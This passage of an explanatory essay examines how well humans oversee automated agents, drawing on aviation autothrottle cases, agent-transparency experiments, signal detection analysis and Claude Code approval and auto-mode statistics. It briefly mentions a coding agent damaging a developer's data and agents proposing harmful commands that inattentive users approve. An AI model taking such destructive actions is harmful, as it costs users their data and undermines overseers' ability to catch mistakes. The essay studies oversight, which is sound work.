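| Level | The autothrottle | The aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceiving** | It is in hold mode | The airspeed is falling |
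| **Understanding** | It won't correct the speed in this mode | The speed is becoming too low for a safe approach |
| **Projecting** | It will leave the thrust at idle | The aircraft will come down short of the runway |

A forward simulation test covers only whether a pilot can predict what the autothrottle will do. Predicting what the aircraft will do depends on this, since thrust affects speed, but it also requires knowing the height, the distance and how a heavy aircraft responds. The developer in the database example predicted her coding agent's next step but not what it would do to her data.

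In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues adapted the three levels into a guide for what an agent's display should include. The first level covers the agent's current goals and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third its projected outcomes and uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments that used this scheme.

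One of these studies did measure how well people predicted an agent. Participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They predicted the robot's future state better when its display included projections than when it showed only plans, or only plans and reasoning. The projections covered the robot's resource use and arrival time, so some participants may have read the answers from the display. The review reports effects on awareness, trust and workload, but not whether participants would have correctly overruled the robot.

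### Choosing between an agent's plans

Other experiments measured that kind of decision directly. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants managed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent. For each mission, they chose between the plan the agent recommended and an alternative. The display showed the basic plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasons, or the plan and reasons with projected outcomes and uncertainty.

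With the fullest display, participants were best at accepting the agent's recommendation when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, and they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues later separated the projections from the uncertainty. Participants again performed best when the display included everything, but this time they took longer to respond as the display showed more.

Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust and workload, not how well people could predict the agent. Participants could already see the agent's recommendation. The projected outcomes may have helped them by describing consequences, the part of situation awareness that remains useful once the agent's choice is known.

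*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives exact figures for a similar task. In the study, 131 undergraduates chose which of two vehicles to send on each mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Conditions such as rain could change these values. An automated adviser recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. Each participant completed 100 missions with a simple display and 100 with a detailed one. The simple display showed how the adviser had weighted the three factors. The detailed display also showed its calculations and projected outcomes.

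The detailed display let people check the adviser's work. If the adviser had overlooked rain, for instance, the rain symbol would appear on the map but not in its calculation. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into 10% of the correct recommendations, so that people who found a mistake had to work out whether it changed which vehicle was better, rather than just reject the advice.

About half of the participants also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned meant 60% or 90% confident.

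| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple display | 86% | 72% |
| Detailed display | 91% | 73% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The first two rows cover everyone, and the last two cover only the participants who saw the adviser's confidence, averaged over both displays.

With the detailed display, people rejected 6.75 correct recommendations per 100 missions, down from 10.5. The number of wrong recommendations they accepted barely changed, from 7 to 6.75. Overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. This is a real improvement if both mistakes are equally bad, but it would be of little help to an overseer who mainly wants to stop harmful actions.

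Signal detection theory helps explain why the gain was so one-sided. Let H be the share of right recommendations that a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The theory then uses two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to agree with the advice. With the detailed display, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and c fell from −0.25 to −0.39. These averages imply that correct rejections would have risen by about 5 percentage points if only d′ had changed. The stronger tendency to agree canceled most of that gain.

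When the adviser's stated confidence was high, people rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice more often. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice didn't measurably change.

Tatasciore and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict the adviser's behavior, so the study can't show whether better forecasts would have improved their choices. They cite earlier work with mixed results. In one experiment, a more detailed display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another, such a display helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew the automation was less reliable, but didn't keep them from relying too much on a more reliable system.

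The usefulness of an agent's reasons can also depend on small details. In an experiment covered by the 2018 review, participants guided a convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. When they knew little about the new route, a brief reason such as "dense fog ahead" made them less likely to follow the agent uncritically. Adding that the report was an hour old removed the benefit. The reviewers suspect that participants didn't know how to interpret the report's age. After an hour, the fog might have cleared or spread.

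### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Software developers now make decisions like these every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it acts or run with automatic approval. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

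These figures could have causes other than experienced users learning to foresee the agent's mistakes and step in. Someone who reviews each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt it, so more interruptions may reflect a different way of working instead of better judgment. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session.

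Anthropic described the trend as a gradual accumulation of trust. It also cautioned that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves. The Greek Courier republished this text as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Trust is also different from knowledge. Pilots in the survey by Hutchins and colleagues became more comfortable as they gained experience, but many of the experienced pilots tested by Sarter and Woods still couldn't predict important parts of the system's behavior.

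Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests, of which 30 would do serious harm. Three very different users could each approve 970:

- One knows what the commands do and refuses exactly the 30 harmful ones.
- Another knows the agent's habits and refuses the 30 requests that seem most out of character. This stops the harmful ones only if they happen to be unusual for the agent.
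- The third pays no attention and refuses 30 at random. On average, this stops about one harmful command and lets 29 through.

The log would contain the same number of approvals for all three, and a larger sample wouldn't solve this. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, but we can't tell from records of clicks what each person expected the agent to do or knew about the command.

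Users may well be approving requests without paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The company has since made auto mode, which removes most of these requests, the default on several plans. It reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent runs longer without stopping, but the result is plausible if many users were approving requests out of habit. The new default also changes the meaning of future usage data, because a user who lets the agent run without asking for approval may never have chosen to.

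Researchers could separate the explanations by asking users two questions in a small sample of requests. Before the command appears, they could ask what the agent will propose. Once it appears, they could ask what the command will change. The questions might make users more attentive than usual, so researchers would also need to compare these users' approvals with those of users who weren't asked.

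### Rare failures and missing comparisons

Unlike most experiments, field evidence involves real stakes and includes failures too rare to appear in a laboratory study. The students in the vehicle study could earn at most 30 Australian dollars for good performance, while a pilot can lose an aircraft and a developer can lose a database. Boeing 777s had used automatic throttles for 18 years by the time investigators published their findings on Flight 214. An hour-long simulator session would be unlikely to produce the same chain of events unless someone had designed it to.

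But an accident report can't show how much a particular gap in knowledge raised the risk. Sixteen of the 20 pilots in the simulator study left out a step needed to abandon a takeoff safely at low speed. If one of them later had an accident in that situation, investigators would probably find the gap and list it as a cause. They wouldn't see the pilots with the same gap who never had to abandon a takeoff, or who did and recovered in time.

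Usage logs can't always show whether a developer was right to approve or refuse an agent's command. They don't record what a refused command would have done, and they may not connect an approved command to data lost a week later. Researchers could recover some of these missing outcomes by running refused commands on a disposable copy of the project. They could also test whether foreseeing the agent's actions or knowing their consequences leads to better decisions. They could randomly assign some users to practice predicting the agent and give others a plain description of what each command will change, then compare the harmful commands each group approves.
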